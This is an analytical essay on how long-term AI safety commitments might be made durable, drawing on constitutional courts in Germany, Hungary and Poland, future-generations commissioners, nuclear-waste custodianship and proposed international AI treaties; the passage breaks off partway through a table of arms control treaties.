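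Suppose a constitution bans the release of dangerous AI models before outside evaluators have tested them, and a later parliament passes a law waiving the tests. Someone with the right to sue can challenge the law, and judges can declare it void because it conflicts with the constitution. Germany, Hungary and Poland each give this job to one specialised court, while in the United States any court can do it and the Supreme Court has the last word. Judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", as Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788, so they rely on officials to obey the ruling, and it is the government that commands the police and collects the taxes.

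### Why the powerful obey judges

In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why powerful politicians accept constitutional limits. A popular president could ignore a court's ruling, yet this happens surprisingly rarely. Levinson explains this largely by self-interest. For example, parties that expect to lose power have reason to want limits on whoever holds it. Josh Chafetz replied that this leaves out morality, and that some politicians obey because they believe they ought to.

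A ruler may gain from a court that could depose him. Myerson, in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), starts from the fact that anyone seeking power must promise rewards to supporters and will be tempted to break those promises once he has won. In his model, people foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can judge recruits only limited support. He can recruit more by organising his supporters into a court with the power to depose him.

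*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats obedience as a problem of coordination among citizens. A ruler can rob one group while the others do nothing, but will fall if all the groups resist together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler tries to seize 3 from group A, that groups A and B each lose 1 by protesting, and that the seizure fails only if both protest.

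| | B stays quiet | B protests |
|---|---|---|
| A stays quiet | A loses 3, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 1 |
| A protests | A loses 4, B loses 0 | A loses 1, B loses 1 |

B does better by staying quiet whatever A does, so the ruler can rob A this year and B the next. B will protest only if it expects to be the next target and believes that A will help those who helped it. B would then lose 2 by protesting both times, compared with 3 by staying quiet now and facing the ruler alone later. If the ruler expects both groups to protest, he won't try to rob either.

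For this to work, the two groups must agree on what counts as an attack. A written constitution helps people who dislike each other recognise the same breach. A cancelled election is easy to recognise, but most voters would need somebody they trusted to tell them that quietly exempting a class of AI models from testing mattered. A court can do that in a ruling, provided people on both sides of politics still trust it.

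Judges can use up that trust. Mittal and Weingast argue in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court* that a court which usually defers to elected politicians may help a constitution survive. This is awkward for an AI safety clause, because its supporters would want judges to resist the government when it most wanted to go ahead.

### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) studied more than 900 constitutions that some 200 past and present states have adopted since 1789. They recorded what each contained and when its country replaced or suspended it. They found that only half last more than 19 years. (The publisher's page gives nine years, but the book notes that its figure matches the 19 years after which Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire.) An article on the same research, *The Lifespan of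 Written Constitutions*, gives a mean of 17 years.

With a half-life of 19 years and a constant risk of replacement, a constitution would have about a 16% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 3% for a listed company and 91% for a Benedictine abbey. The risk isn't constant, though, since wars and other crises make replacement more likely. Elkins and colleagues' 2007 draft also treats ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat.

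Constitutions seem to last longer if many groups took part in writing them, if they are reasonably easy to amend, and if they are detailed. Groups that helped write a constitution have something in it to defend, amendment lets a country fix a problem without replacing the whole document, and detail makes breaches easier to spot. The evidence that these features cause constitutions to last is only moderate, because a country whose politics are already calm will find it easier both to write an inclusive constitution and to keep it.

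The American constitution, the oldest of all, fits the theory badly because a small group wrote it, it is short, and it is extremely hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's is a better model, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). By then, Norway had made 316 amendments since 1814. The newspaper notes, though, that Norway's foreign ministry funds the programme that published their paper.

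Amendments that help a constitution last may remove a particular promise from it. Norway's original constitution banned Jews and Jesuits from the country. Parliament removed the ban on Jews in 1851 and the ban on Jesuits in 1956, and both changes doubtless made the constitution more secure. An AI safety clause in a flexible constitution could be removed in the same way while the constitution survived. A clause can also outlast its constitution, because the drafters of a new constitution often copy clauses from the old one.

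### Rights with an organisation behind them

Some promises benefit more than others from being in a constitution. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg distinguished rights that people exercise through an organisation, such as forming a trade union or a political party, from those they exercise alone, such as free expression. They expected only the first kind to make a difference, because a union has staff, money and members, and will fight for its own existence.

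It is hard to test whether constitutional rights change how governments behave, because governments that already respect a right may be the ones that write it down. Chilton and Versteeg tried to correct for this in data from 186 countries by estimating and controlling for each country's general tendency to adopt constitutional rights. Countries that adopted organisational rights respected them better afterwards, while adopting individual rights made no detectable difference. Their later book, *How constitutional rights matter* (2020), adds case studies from five countries and survey experiments in Turkey and the United States. It counts religious freedom as an organisational right because churches defend it.

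The correction works only if a country's general support for rights explains most of why it adopts a particular right. Strong unions may have pushed for the right to unionise, and their strength would then explain both the clause and the respect for it. People also score governments' behaviour from human rights reports, and governments can hide torture more easily than a ban on a political party. Finding no effect from individual rights is therefore weaker evidence than finding an effect from organisational rights.

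Even so, the result counts against an AI safety clause that only gives everyone a right to be safe from dangerous systems, because nobody's job would depend on it. Katerina Linos describes organisational rights as having "built-in advocates", but the drafters of an AI clause would have to deliberately create an advocate for it.

### Germany's court and the climate ruling

Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, no majority can amend away the protection of human dignity, democracy, the federal system or the rule of law. Unamendable clauses are now common. Yaniv Roznai, a scholar of constitutional law, found them in 54% of the constitutions adopted between 1989 and 2013, compared with 17% of those adopted before 1945.

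Unamendable clauses can protect bad promises as well as good ones. The American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and Congress's ban took effect on the first day of that year. Such a clause cannot survive a revolution or a government that ignores the court. But it does stop a government from presenting the destruction of democracy as an ordinary amendment, which in Weingast's terms makes the breach easier to see.

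For 75 years, much of the German constitutional court's protection was in an ordinary statute that a simple majority could change. After seeing governments in Hungary and Poland weaken their constitutional courts, the main parties amended the Basic Law in December 2024. The Basic Law now sets the number of judges at 16, limits them to a single 12-year term and states that their rulings bind the rest of government. Changing any of this requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But the rule that judges need a two-thirds vote to be elected is still in the statute, so a future majority could lower that threshold and choose judges alone. The two-thirds rule can also delay appointments. In July 2025 the parliament called off votes on three candidates after conservative members turned against one of them, and it didn't fill the seats until September.

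The German constitutional court's climate ruling of March 2021 is the closest precedent for a long-term AI commitment. A 2019 law required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but specified too little about cuts after that. Several groups of mostly young people challenged the law. The judges used an estimate by the government's environmental advisers that Germany could emit 6.7 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its share to limit warming to 1.75°C. The law allowed Germany to emit nearly all of that by 2030. People who were young in 2021 would then have faced drastic restrictions on how they travelled, heated their homes and worked, so the court held that the law already threatened their future freedom.

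The judges told parliament to say by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030, but they did not order a stricter target for 2030 itself. Parliament went further within about three months, raising the 2030 target to 65% and moving the net-zero date from 2050 to 2045.

This is impressive, but several things made it easy for the government to obey the court. Climate policy was popular, an election was five months away, and most of the sacrifice was in the future. In 2024 parliament loosened the rules that had held each ministry to yearly targets. The court relied on a constitutional duty to protect the environment "with responsibility towards future generations". Parliament added that duty in 1994, and it is generally thought to lie outside the constitution's unamendable core. An AI clause added today would probably have the same status, so a two-thirds vote in each chamber could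 remove it.

### How Hungary's government took over its court

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies won 53% of the vote in 2010 and 68% of the seats. A two-thirds majority in Hungary's single-chamber parliament could change anything in the constitution. A 1995 amendment required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but two thirds could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz did.

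Every step that followed was formally legal. Poland's Law and Justice party, by contrast, won the 2015 election with 38% of the vote and far fewer than two thirds of the seats, so it had to break the rules.

| When | What the government did | What might have blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010 | Ended the opposition's say in nominating judges | A second vote after the next election |
| Hungary, 2010 | Barred the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, after it struck down a tax | An unamendable power of review |
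| Hungary, 2011 | Raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats | Leaving new seats empty until after an election |
| Hungary, 2012 | Ended the right of any citizen to challenge a law | A protected right to sue |
| Hungary, 2013 | Barred the court from judging the content of amendments | An earlier ruling that claimed this power, as India's Supreme Court made in 1973 |
| Poland, 2015 | Refused to swear in judges already elected, and elected others | Letting judges take office without the president |
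| Poland, 2015 | Required 13 of the 15 judges to hear major cases | Procedure fixed in the constitution |
| Poland, 2016 | Declined to print rulings, so that they had no legal effect | Letting the court publish its own rulings |
| Poland, 2016 | Put an ally in temporary charge when the chief justice's term ended | A fixed rule for who takes over |

The last two Hungarian steps were probably the most thorough. In December 2012 and January 2013, the court still struck down laws on sleeping in public places and on advance registration for voters. The Orange Files' *The Constitutional Court* notes that the limits Fidesz imposed would have made many such rulings impossible. Kim Lane Scheppele told a US congressional commission in 2013 that the government had amended its new constitution four times in 15 months, each time with only its own bloc's votes.

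Requiring a second vote after an election would have delayed Fidesz by four years but might not have stopped it, because the party won two thirds of the seats again in 2014 under electoral rules it had rewritten. A more proportional electoral system would have been a better defence. Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote in 2022, and its opponents won 70% with the same share in April 2026 (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). A single party in Hungary has repeatedly reached the two-thirds threshold alone, although the threshold is meant to require agreement between the main parties.

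### Repairing the court in Budapest

Péter Magyar's party, TISZA, used its 2026 majority much as Fidesz had used its own. On 13 July, parliament passed the seventeenth amendment, which removed the president of the republic. It also restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15, including the court's president. The public had five days to comment on the amendment. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), Fidesz had lifted the age limit in 2013 to keep five of its preferred judges.

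The amendment also gave power back to the court, whose judges can again choose their own president and review laws on public finances. But the government used the amendment to remove the country's president, when it could have tried to impeach him in a process conducted by the constitutional court. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, warns that any later government with two thirds of the seats could use the precedent. The president objected but signed the amendment, saying he respected the letter of the law (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026).

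Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, argue that an age limit is a poor proxy for the real problem. They say parliament should have removed more judges, by ending the term of every judge whom one party had chosen alone, and then given today's opposition a real say in electing the replacements. TISZA did not do this. On 27 July it elected a new judge while Fidesz boycotted the vote, according to ta3's *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu* (2026). The government has promised a new constitution after wide consultation and a referendum. If that happens, the current constitution will have lasted slightly less time than the average constitution.

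Long terms kept many of Fidesz's appointees in office after its election defeat, but the president and four of the constitutional judges lost their posts within five months. A supermajority rule protects whoever last used it only until a rival wins a supermajority.

### Two sets of judges in Warsaw

The side that later claimed to be defending Poland's constitutional court started the dispute over it. Shortly before the 2015 election, its majority in the outgoing parliament elected five judges, two of them to seats that would not fall vacant until after the new parliament had met. President Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament elected five others, and he swore most of them in overnight, hours before the court ruled that three of the original five elections had been valid. Law and Justice therefore had three judges in seats to which others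 had already been validly elected.

Tens of thousands of people protested, which is roughly the response needed under Weingast's theory. But the governing party's supporters did not join them, and the earlier parliament's overreach gave those supporters a reason to see the dispute as ordinary politics. Although the breach was visible, it did not unite the two sides because they disagreed about who had committed it.

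Donald Tusk's coalition came to power in 2023 and ignored the court's rulings for more than two years. In 2026 the coalition began to fill the court's vacancies. President Karol Nawrocki, who is aligned with the opposition, refused to swear in five of its eight choices, which again turned a largely ceremonial oath into a veto. The government weakened its own case by choosing one of its former ministers, whose election Notes From Poland reported in *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026).

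On 30 October the eight judges took control of the building. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) reports that one of them invoked a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head when the chief justice cannot act, and then suspended the chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski. A fixed rule of succession might have blocked the takeover of 2016, but in 2026 such a rule helped one side carry out what the other called a coup. *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (Notes From Poland, 2026) describes Święczkowski's supporters cutting through the fence with a power tool while police kept him out.

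A disciplinary court extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months on 26 November. He rejects the decision and calls his opponents "robed usurpers", according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). Even if the new judges have the better legal argument, half the country may ignore their rulings. Law and Justice captured the court in about a year, and after three years in office its opponents have not restored one that both sides accept.

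### An AI safety clause in court

Suppose Germany adds this clause to its constitution in 2030: "No one may release an AI system capable of causing mass deaths until an independent evaluator has published its tests. Parliament shall set the safety standard and review it every two years." In 2045 a new parliament exempts any model that the armed forces also use. Nearly every large developer has a military contract, so the exemption covers most of the industry.

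The evidence in this case would be simple, because the judges would mainly have to compare two texts. If a company released a model without any tests, the judges could check the dates, which would be almost as simple. A claim that the standard was too weak would be much harder to judge. In the climate case, the judges had a published estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI risk. If experts disagreed, the judges would probably defer to parliament unless its standard was plainly inadequate. The drafters would therefore do better to write duties that a judge can check, such as publishing a test, than to promise safety in general.

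In 1978 Germany's constitutional court upheld a law on nuclear reactors that required precautions in line with "the state of science and technology" but set no technical limits. Opponents thought this was too vague. The judges reasoned that a fixed limit would soon be out of date, and they accepted that citizens must bear whatever small risk remained beyond what anyone could foresee. An AI clause could likewise tie precautions to current knowledge. If it instead applied only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, developers might reach the same abilities with less. Elkins and colleagues found that detail helps constitutions last, which suggests that the clause should specify who must do what and by when, and leave the technical standard to a body that can revise it.

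The court's slowness would be a problem. The first of the climate complaints reached it in 2018, more than two years before the ruling, but a company can release a model in an afternoon. The court can suspend a law while it considers a case, but judges are reluctant to do so. The clause should make publication of the tests a condition of release, so that delay in court would not benefit the developer.

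Someone would still have to bring the case. A quarter of the members of the German parliament can ask the court to review a law, which helps if the opposition cares about the issue. Individuals would have to show that the exemption affected them personally. The German judges accepted such complaints in a 2021 climate case, even though climate change affects everybody, but American courts usually turn away people who complain of a risk shared by the whole public. The German court also refused to hear two environmental associations in their own right. The AI clause could avoid these obstacles by giving the evaluators a right to sue and a guaranteed budget. They would have a selfish reason to sue, since the exemption would take away most of their work.

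None of these people would be suing on behalf of the future generations that the clause was partly meant to protect. In the climate ruling, the judges held that the state has duties concerning people not yet born, but that those people have no rights of their own. The drafters could give a public official the power to sue on behalf of future generations.

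## Offices for future generations and custodians of nuclear waste

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed an official to represent people not yet born. Engineers who bury nuclear waste must protect people much further into the future, and most plan as though no official will be there to help.

### Israel's commissioner

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in March 2001. Under the *Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14)* (2001), the commissioner received every bill and could identify those that would significantly affect future generations in any of 12 fields, from natural resources to technology. Committees then had to invite him to their debates, and a summary of his opinion went to the whole Knesset with the bill. He could also demand documents from any body the state auditor inspected, unless a minister objected on grounds such as national security.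 The commission's own description, published by the World Future Council (2016), adds a right to initiate bills, but the law mentions only recommendations.

Knesset committees also had to give the commissioner reasonable time to prepare an opinion. *Knesset Commission for Future Generations*, by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (2017), calls this power of delay perhaps his most significant. The power was limited because the law let each committee's chair decide how much time was reasonable. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge and the only person to hold the post, rarely used it because a commissioner who did so "risks drawing antagonism from all sides".

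The law gave the office a separate line in the Knesset's budget but left its staffing to a Knesset committee. By June 2003 Shoham had three half-time specialists to cover all 12 fields, according to the minutes of a Knesset subcommittee (2003). He had asked for more, but members told him that the country was under siege and had no money. He relied on free research from universities, and the subcommittee's chair warned him that it might reflect the universities' own views. Even so, by his count the office dealt with 273 matters in five years, including 93 bills. One of the matters was a shortfall of 137 billion shekels in the pension funds, which he said the next generation would have to pay.

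Shoham's term ended in 2006, soon after an election had brought in a new government and a new Speaker, and nobody succeeded him. By October, the House Committee's agenda (2006) included a bill to abolish the post. Akerman and Garma report in *The Future Generations Commission* that some of the staff moved to other jobs in the Knesset and others lost their jobs. The 2001 law required the Speaker to appoint a successor at least 30 days before a term ended, but only "as far as possible". It also provided for a member of the commissioner's staff to stand in, but this provision was of little use after the staff had left.

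The House Committee debated a repeal bill in November 2010. The minutes (2010) record that Moshe Gafni, a sponsor, complained that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty and concluded that it should repeal the law. The other sponsor, Yariv Levin, said he could argue with a fellow member as an equal but not with "the oracle of Delphi". He was happy to receive forecasts from the Knesset's research centre but thought only elected representatives should decide what was good for future generations. Shoham offered to give up the power of delay and even the title of commissioner. The committee still approved the bill by four votes to one, and the Knesset repealed the law the following month.

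Levin's objection was reasonable because almost every law affects future generations. The commissioner could therefore take a side on nearly anything and claim to speak for people who could not contradict him. An AI commissioner who only checked whether companies and ministers had kept specific promises would be less open to this objection.

Members of three successive parliaments tried to bring the office back. The 2021 bill would have given the commissioner a single seven-year term, which removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. But it set no deadline for filling a vacancy and limited any stand-in to six months, so it offered less protection than the law it was meant to replace against the kind of vacancy that had ended the office.

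### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's office began with a pressure group called Védegylet, or Protect the Future. László Sólyom, a former president of the constitutional court, drafted a bill for the group in 2000, and two members of parliament introduced it without success in 2001. The group then acted as a shadow ombudsman, taking up environmental cases and publishing annual reports. By 2007 Sólyom was the country's president, and all five parties in parliament agreed to create the office, according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009* (2009).

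Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, became the first ombudsman in 2008, and Converge puts his staff at about 40. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and comment on draft laws. The burden fell mainly on developers and the authorities that gave them permits. For example, he opposed a straw-burning power station near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage Site.

On 1 January 2012, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office under a new constitution. The ombudsman for future generations became a deputy to a general commissioner, and can now go to the constitutional court only through that commissioner. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, think this works well because each official can support the other. In 2013, when the town of Ózd closed public water taps because poor families had not paid their bills, the two officials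 jointly argued that everybody has a right to a minimum of drinking water. But Szabó is hardly neutral, since he was the deputy from 2012 to 2016, according to his official biography. It would be more informative to know how often the commissioner refused when a deputy wanted to go to court.

Hungary's office has at least survived, unlike Israel's. The constitution names it, and parliament has continued to fill the post, electing Gyula Bándi in 2017 by 178 votes to 5 (Daily News Hungary, *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*).

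The same reform abolished Hungary's data protection ombudsman before his term ended. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2014 that this was illegal, because EU law requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority. No treaty required an ombudsman for future generations, so Fülöp's office had no similar protection. An AI inspectorate would be harder to downgrade if a treaty required the country to have one.

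### The Welsh commissioner

The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires Welsh public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner advises and monitors them. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years and set the office's budget of roughly £1.6 million a year. Hungary's Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, in a summary of foreign models, puts the staff at about 20, some on loan from other public bodies. Staff who expect to return to a body they are monitoring may be reluctant to annoy it.

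The commissioner can review how a public body works and make recommendations, and the body must follow them or publish its reasons for not doing so. But the commissioner cannot block a decision or fine anyone. The courts have done little to strengthen the Act. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge the closure of a school, and called the Act's duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

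The office's best-known success came in the same year, when First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled a motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, had opposed the road, but a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made.

Evaluations of the Act have been lukewarm. A committee of the Welsh parliament found in 2021 that late and short-term funding made it hard for public bodies to plan ahead. In *No Time to Lose* (2025), Wales's auditor general concluded that the Act had made a difference but had not produced the system-wide change it was meant to. The Act requires the auditor general to examine how public bodies apply it, so a government that silenced the commissioner would still face criticism from someone else.

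| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main powers | See documents, attend committees, ask for time | Investigate complaints, comment on draft laws | Make recommendations that bodies must follow or answer |
| Staff | Three half-time specialists in 2003 | About 40 in 2008 | About 20 |
| Who felt the cost | Members of parliament | Developers and permit authorities | Public bodies and ministers |
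| What happened | Vacant from 2006, abolished in 2010 | Deputy to another official since 2012 | Second commissioner appointed in 2023 |

González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes institutions that take decisions away from politicians, as central banks do, from rules that deter politicians from treating later generations unfairly. The three offices were a weak version of the second kind, because the main penalty they could impose was embarrassment. Israel's commissioner embarrassed the people who controlled his budget and chose his successor. The Welsh commissioner spends much more time on councils and hospitals, which cannot abolish the office. That may explain why the Welsh office has survived, but Labour, which created it, also ran the Welsh government throughout the office's first ten years.

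The easiest improvement would be to let a commissioner stay in office until a successor takes over. Under that rule, the Knesset would have had to vote openly to remove Shoham in 2006 rather than just let his term run out.

### The hundred-year rule

Since 1982, American rules for burying low-level nuclear waste, such as contaminated tools and filters, have required the government to own the site and control access to it. But these institutional controls "may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after the site has closed and the government has taken over. The government may well guard the site for longer, but nobody is allowed to count on that when deciding whether the site is safe.

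The design has to protect anyone who later digs there by accident. Operators must bury the most radioactive waste allowed at these sites at least five metres down, or under a barrier built to last 500 years. This works because much of the danger disappears in that time. Caesium-137, a common ingredient, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about 10% is left after 100 years and 0.001% after 500. The rules allow only traces of plutonium because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years and would still have almost 99% of its radioactivity after 500 years.

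The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reported in *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) that at least 109 of 144 sites where the country had made nuclear weapons would probably never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It told planners to assume that many of the barriers at these sites, and many of the arrangements for looking after them, would eventually fail. It recommended removing as much contamination as possible and using several kinds of protection, so that one failure would not be a disaster.

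Love Canal shows that a written warning can fail within 25 years even when the document survives. In 1953 a chemical company sold its waste dump in Niagara Falls, New York, to the local school board for one dollar, with a deed that mentioned the buried chemicals. The board built a school there, and developers built houses next to it. Families had to leave in 1978.

### Burial, markers and archives

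The most reliable response is to put the waste where it needs no custodian. Finland plans to seal used reactor fuel in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them more than 400 metres down in ancient rock. Finnish law requires a design that stays safe without anyone monitoring it after closure. The repository will still need competent staff for the century or so it takes to fill. In 2014 a drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository in New Mexico, because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The plant stopped accepting waste for about three years.

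Burial can also go wrong, and correcting it can be very expensive. Between 1967 and 1978, West Germany put about 126,000 containers of waste in Asse, an old salt mine. Water later began to leak in, and the German government now plans to remove the containers. If the builders have misunderstood the rock, a very capable institution has to look after a site that was supposed to need no guardian.

Markers are meant to warn people who have forgotten what is below them. In the early 1990s, two teams of experts designed markers to work for 10,000 years at the New Mexico plant. They proposed ideas such as a field of enormous stone spikes and warnings in several languages. But a huge, frightening monument could make people curious, as Egyptian tombs did with robbers. Warnings sometimes work. A stone in the Japanese village of Aneyoshi is inscribed with a warning not to build below it, and the village's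 houses escaped the 2011 tsunami. But people elsewhere had built on low ground despite similar stones.

Archives can hold far more information than a stone marker, but they are useful only if someone knows they exist. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body based in Paris, ran a project from 2011 to 2018 on preserving records, knowledge and memory across generations. The project described 35 mechanisms that countries could combine, including archives, land registers, museums and local customs, rather than searching for one perfect message. It also recommended a short "key information file" for each site, written for ordinary readers and kept in many places, alongside a larger set of technical records. This advice makes sense for old AI models too, because technical records are little use unless somebody knows that the model existed and why it was dangerous.

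### The atomic priesthood

In 1984 the linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed an "atomic priesthood" of physicists, linguists, anthropologists and other experts who would choose their own successors. He was writing for an American government programme on how to warn people about buried nuclear waste for 10,000 years. Languages change too much for one message to last that long, so each message would need to survive for only about three generations and would include instructions to rewrite it before it became unreadable. The priesthood would pass on the truth about the site, while everybody else would learn legends and rituals that made them afraid of it.

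Rewriting the message every century for 10,000 years would require 100 handovers. If each had a 99% chance of success, the chance of all 100 succeeding would be about 37%. For a 90% chance overall, each handover would need a 99.9% chance of success. Sebeok himself doubted that later generations would obey the instructions.

Critics also worried that the priesthood would be a self-perpetuating board with secret knowledge and no outside check, so it could use people's fear for its own purposes. Another worry was that the legends would be lies, and that people who stopped believing them might dig because they thought the danger was a superstition. An AI safety body would face a similar problem if it exaggerated a risk to keep the public's support, since the public might then ignore its accurate warnings as well.

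### AI safeguards that need no guardian

The useful test for an AI safeguard is what happens if the people looking after it leave.

| Safeguard | If its guardians leave |
|---|---|
| Deleting every copy of a dangerous model | It still works until someone trains a similar model |
| Chips that stop unless an outside body renews their licence | The chips stop |
| Keeping a model on computers with no network connection | It works until someone connects them or removes a disk |
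| Preserving a model's weights | The storage decays or nobody can read it |
| Banning a line of research | Someone eventually resumes it |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | The evaluations end |

Deleting a model comes closest to deep burial, but the knowledge of how to make one remains. Smallpox poses a similar problem. Laboratories destroyed or gave up their stocks after eradication, until only one American and one Russian collection officially remained. Then in 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a related virus, largely from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Training a model to a given level of ability also tends to get cheaper each year, so deletion may only delay its re-creation. It is also difficult to prove that nobody has kept a copy.

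Chips with an expiring licence have a different advantage because they stop working if nobody renews it. An AI company would have to persuade the outside body to renew the licence before it could continue, whereas under an ordinary ban the regulator has to act to stop the company. Engineers would still need to make the chips hard to tamper with, and a hospital that relied on them could be in serious trouble if the licensing body collapsed. Older chips without the restriction would also keep working until they wore out.

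Keeping a model on computers without a network connection is a weaker physical limit than burying nuclear waste. Nobody has much reason to dig up the waste, but a model that could make its owner rich will attract thieves, including some of the staff. Guards would have to protect it for as long as it remained valuable.

If everyone forgets an encrypted archive of a model's weights and loses the keys, thieves cannot use the model, but the promise to preserve it has failed. A promise to preserve weights therefore always needs a guardian. A halt to research also needs one, because researchers can start again in any country with enough computing power. Somebody has to keep checking that they haven't, as international inspectors do for nuclear material.

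AI regulators could adopt a version of the hundred-year rule. A company that wanted to keep a dangerous model would have to show that the public would still be safe if its own security team, board and trustees stopped doing their jobs after, say, ten years. For example, it might arrange for the weights to be deleted at that point unless an outside body decided to keep them. If it could not show this, the regulator could require it to delete the model now or pay in advance for a guardian independent of the company.

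## International organisations and arms control treaties

Only governments acting together could give inspectors the access they would need to enforce a halt on AI research. Campaigners and researchers have drafted plans for international bodies to enforce such a halt, and some of these bodies would have to last for decades.

### What the plans ask for

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks), published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Its plan is for countries to first pass laws and create regulators to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions to keep these measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, and scientists would eventually work out how to build powerful AI that people can control. This order looks wrong because rivalry would threaten the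 ban from its first year. The plan also relies on independent national regulators, which one-party states such as China rarely allow.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. The agreement has no end date and would continue until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought the research needed to reach that point might take decades.

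The draft agreement would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading models needed in 2025. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored building.

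The agreement also restricts research, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in about four years, and its makers would no longer need the inspectors' permission. After 20 years the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 3.5 billion. That last figure is only illustrative, but a treaty limit that was never updated would soon be useless.

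Other plans take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. It has existed since 1957 and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that would monitor how each country regulated its AI companies. Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear supplies because many steps in making them involve only one to three companies each, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agency would supervise advanced AI rather than stop it, so it would have no natural end date. Belfield expects it to take years or decades to build.

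Even supporters of a treaty disagree about what it should forbid. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose main limits on training ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a milder plan in which the United States and China would verify a slowdown, so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year.

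### Dead organisations and zombies

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and reported in 2020 that more than a third had died. The dataset she used counts bodies with at least three member states, regular meetings and a permanent secretariat. Members can end an organisation by dissolving it, merging it into another or ceasing to use it. Some of these organisations had two centuries in which to fail and others only a few years, so the share that died is not an annual rate. In a later article, she found that outside shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause of death, and that new organisations, small ones and those without a central structure were the most vulnerable. An AI agency would be new, and a war between its main members is one of the shocks it would most need to survive.

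An organisation can also survive while achieving little. In a 2018 article, Julia Gray sorted about 70 organisations for economic cooperation by whether they were still active and making progress towards their goals. About 52% were doing both, 10% were essentially dead and 38% were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress. Zombies therefore made up about 42% of the organisations that still existed. Many of the organisations she studied promote regional trade, so the proportion may be different for arms inspectorates.

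A zombie inspectorate, which still exists but no longer does its job, could be worse than none, because governments would believe somebody was checking. Gray found that organisations were more likely to be working if they could attract good staff and had some freedom from their members. An AI agency would struggle with both, since it would compete for engineers with some of the richest companies in the world and answer to governments with a lot to hide.

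### Five weapons treaties

Arms control offers a closer comparison, though there are too few treaties for more than tentative conclusions.

| Treaty and year it took effect | Members | Verification | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | 191 | International inspectors | 3 months | In force, with one withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | More than 180 | No inspectorate | 3 months | In force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
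| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 2 | Mainly satellites | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
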